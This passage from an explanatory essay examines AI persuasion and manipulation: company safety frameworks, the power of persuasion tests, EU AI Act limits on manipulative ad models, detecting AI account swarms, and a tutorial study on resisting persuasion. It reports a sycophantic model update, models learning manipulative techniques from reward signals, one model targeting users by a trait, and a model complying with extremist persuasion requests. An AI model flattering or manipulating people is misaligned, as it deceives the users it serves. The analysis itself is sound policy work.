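OpenAI is partly right about influence operations, because a test of one model in conversation can't reveal a network of fake accounts, while the company can see suspicious patterns among its customers. But it can't monitor open models that people run on their own computers, and in the *Science* study, reward-model selection made such models considerably more persuasive. Monitoring for misuse is also aimed at customers with bad intentions, so it can miss problems that come from the company's own training. The flattering GPT-4o update of 2025 was one such problem, and it reached every user before OpenAI recognised it.

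In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its rules, Google added manipulation to its own. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes the change as applying the company's research on how AI manipulates people. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests for manipulation (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Under the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google, 2026), a model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this is reasonably likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

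Google calls this level exploratory too. It recommends fairly modest security for models that reach it, because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. The two companies seem to agree that persuasion is slow, but Google kept it in its framework with lighter precautions instead of excluding it. In April 2026, Google added lower warning levels to catch less extreme risks sooner, but not for manipulation. A model that misled millions of shoppers into slightly worse purchases might never come near the critical level.

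The first published result, in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), was that Gemini 3 Pro changed people's minds more than material without generative AI did, but not significantly more than earlier models did. The model stayed below the threshold that would trigger a closer look.

A test that finds a model "not significantly more" persuasive can still miss a gain that would be useful to a persuader. If Akbulut and colleagues had split their 10,101 participants evenly among nine studies and three conditions, each condition would have had about 370 people. Assuming, as before, that individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 15 pp, a comparison of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 3 pp or more. Selection with a reward model made open models 2.3 pp more persuasive in the *Science* study, which is less than this threshold. Several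 small gains in successive models could each go undetected, so a developer should also compare every new model with a fixed old one.

Counting manipulative wording cannot replace such tests, because Akbulut and colleagues found that its frequency did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds. Their results also differed between countries and subjects. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes the method as a way to measure manipulation in the real world, but cautions that the studies took place in a controlled setting and may not predict everyday behaviour. Google has published the materials, so others can repeat the studies with different models and audiences. By October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) included independent external testing in its section on manipulation.

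A model's ability to persuade also differs from its willingness to do so for harmful purposes. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would argue for things such as radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, even though Google is the one company of the three with a formal threshold for manipulation. Refusals help against a user with an obviously harmful request, but Dalmiere and colleagues removed an open model's refusals with a little training. Refusals also don't limit ordinary requests, such as writing a more clickable ad, because a model has no reason to refuse them.

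### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The law is a firmer limit than a company's own framework, which the company can change whenever it likes. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative uses of AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only if several conditions are all met, so a regulator would have to show that each one held for a model like AdLlama, trained on clicks and offered to advertisers in the EU.

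| Condition | Difficulty with an ad model trained on clicks |
|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | The developer asked for clicks, not for manipulation |
| It aims to distort behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | A higher click rate doesn't show whether people understood less |
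| People take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | About two extra people in 1,000 click, and nobody knows which two |
| This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Click records contain no losses |

The developer's lack of intent may not be a complete defence. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques if reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards them, even if its provider did not want them. However, under the Act, ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation, so the regulator would have to read the ads and show that the model gets clicks by deceiving people, for example with invented deadlines.

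The third condition is easier to meet for a group than for an individual. A randomised test can show that the wording caused 2,000 more clicks per million views, even if no one can identify which people clicked because of it. Because the company's own A/B test would be the best evidence against it, regulators have a strong reason to demand such records, but the company also has a reason not to keep them.

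The greatest obstacle to applying the Act is showing significant harm. Suppose the ads get 100 million views and 200,000 additional clicks. If 2 per cent of those who click buy something and each buyer loses £10, 4,000 people lose £40,000 in total. The Act covers harm to groups and harm that accumulates over time, so the total may count, but each person's loss is trivial. A companion chatbot that encourages a gambler to keep betting would be a much clearer case, because it could cause significant harm to one user.

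A second part of Article 5 bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. A model may recognise vulnerabilities that the law does not list. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, for example, one model learned to target users who liked the colour red.

The EU's consumer rules on unfair commercial practices prohibit misleading claims that are likely to change an average consumer's decision, even if the claims cause no significant harm. A shop that calls a plastic watch case silicone could break these rules whether a person or a model wrote the description. The rules don't cover political persuasion, because voters are not buying anything.

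The AI Act places separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties and lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks to assess. The code covers influence on large populations or on people who make important decisions, so a developer has to consider the risk before anyone has suffered harm. But the assessment can be superficial, as OpenAI's framework shows. Meta, whose experiments with clicks and hearts are among the best documented, announced in 2025 that it would not sign the code, but the Act still requires it to demonstrate compliance in another way.

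### Political advertising and labels

EU rules on political advertising, which have applied since October 2025, restrict the data that tailoring needs. Political ads must carry a label and state who paid for them, and advertisers may target people online only with data those people have provided and agreed to have used for that purpose. The rules also forbid profiling by sensitive characteristics such as religion or ethnic origin. Meta and Google stopped accepting political ads in the EU rather than adapt. That ended the testing of such ads on their platforms, but it also deprived honest campaigns of an inexpensive way to reach voters. Covert networks of fake accounts will ignore the labelling requirement.

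Other laws require chatbots to disclose that they are artificial. The AI Act requires providers to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and set this duty to begin in August 2026. Since 2019, California has prohibited bots from hiding that they are artificial in order to sell something or influence a vote. These laws protect people from false identities such as the invented counsellor on Reddit, but people can know they are talking to a bot without knowing its purpose. Participants in Velez and colleagues' experiment knew they were using a chatbot, but not that it had instructions to change their minds.

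Labelling messages as AI-generated or potentially biased may not weaken them much either. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which such labels did not reliably reduce the messages' influence. It is reasonable for readers to be persuaded anyway if the message contains a good argument, since coming from a machine doesn't make the argument worse. A label that named the sponsor and the goal would be more informative, and would disadvantage the sponsor more.

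### Finding coordinated accounts

Platforms can look for groups of accounts that behave too much alike to be independent, without having to decide which opinions are true. But AI accounts can vary their wording and posting times to avoid detection. Schroeder and colleagues expect platforms and campaign operators to keep adapting to each other indefinitely, so the realistic aim is to make campaigns more expensive. They propose continuous monitoring with public audits, and having researchers test the detectors on simulated swarms of AI accounts. They would also let users hide or mark suspicious posts, although a swarm could send false reports to get its opponents' posts marked.

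Detection errors limit how a platform can act against suspected fake accounts. Suppose 1 per cent of a million accounts are fake, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 2 per cent of the real ones. It flags 9,000 fake accounts and 19,800 real ones, so if the platform removed every flagged account, more than two-thirds of those removed would be real. Members of a genuine protest movement are especially at risk, because they, like coordinated fake accounts, post similar things at the same time. The platform could instead use the flags to choose accounts for closer inspection, but it would then have to review 28,800 cases.

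Because fake accounts can increase a platform's revenue, Schroeder and colleagues suggest barring non-compliant platforms from advertising markets or app stores rather than relying on voluntary action. They recognise that a government could use such powers selectively against platforms it dislikes, and that badly designed rules could stifle new kinds of network. Their riskiest proposal is to let defensive AI accounts answer a campaign with openly labelled messages. They would allow this only under independent oversight, since a government could use the same accounts to drown out its critics.

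### Teaching people to resist

Fan and colleagues tested whether people become harder to persuade once they understand how a language model learns. In their tutorial, LLMimic, participants play the part of the model. They predict the next word, then imitate example answers, then choose between two answers to earn a higher reward. A counter shows how each choice changes their score. Some exercises are directly about persuasion, such as writing messages about losing weight or seeing how a model uses emotional appeals.

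The study included 274 US adults, of whom 141 did the tutorial and 133 watched a video about the history of AI. Each then interacted with one of three GPT-4o-based agents. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money without giving a cause, and one helped to book a hotel while promoting certain "featured" hotels. People who had done the tutorial had 42 per cent lower odds of doing what the agent wanted (p = 0.045). If half of the control group had complied, about 37 per cent of the tutorial group would have done so. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that figure runs from about 25 per cent to just under 50 per cent, so the true benefit could be large or close to nothing.

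The participants met the agent in the same session as the tutorial, so the study can't show whether the protection lasts. It also doesn't show that people learned to tell good requests from bad ones, because the share who agreed fell in all three situations, including the charity appeal. Among those who paid, people who had done the tutorial gave more to the charity than the control group did ($71.81 compared with $62.54) and less to the agent without a cause ($43.18 compared with $60.82). This is the pattern one would hope for, but the groups were small, and the tutorial may have affected who agreed to pay.

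People who had done the tutorial rated the hotel agent as more ethical than the control group did, by 5.57 to 4.88 on average, although it was steering them towards featured hotels. Fan and colleagues count this as an improvement, but it is a reason for caution, because it could equally mean that knowing how a model works made people more comfortable with an assistant that influenced them through the order in which it listed hotels.
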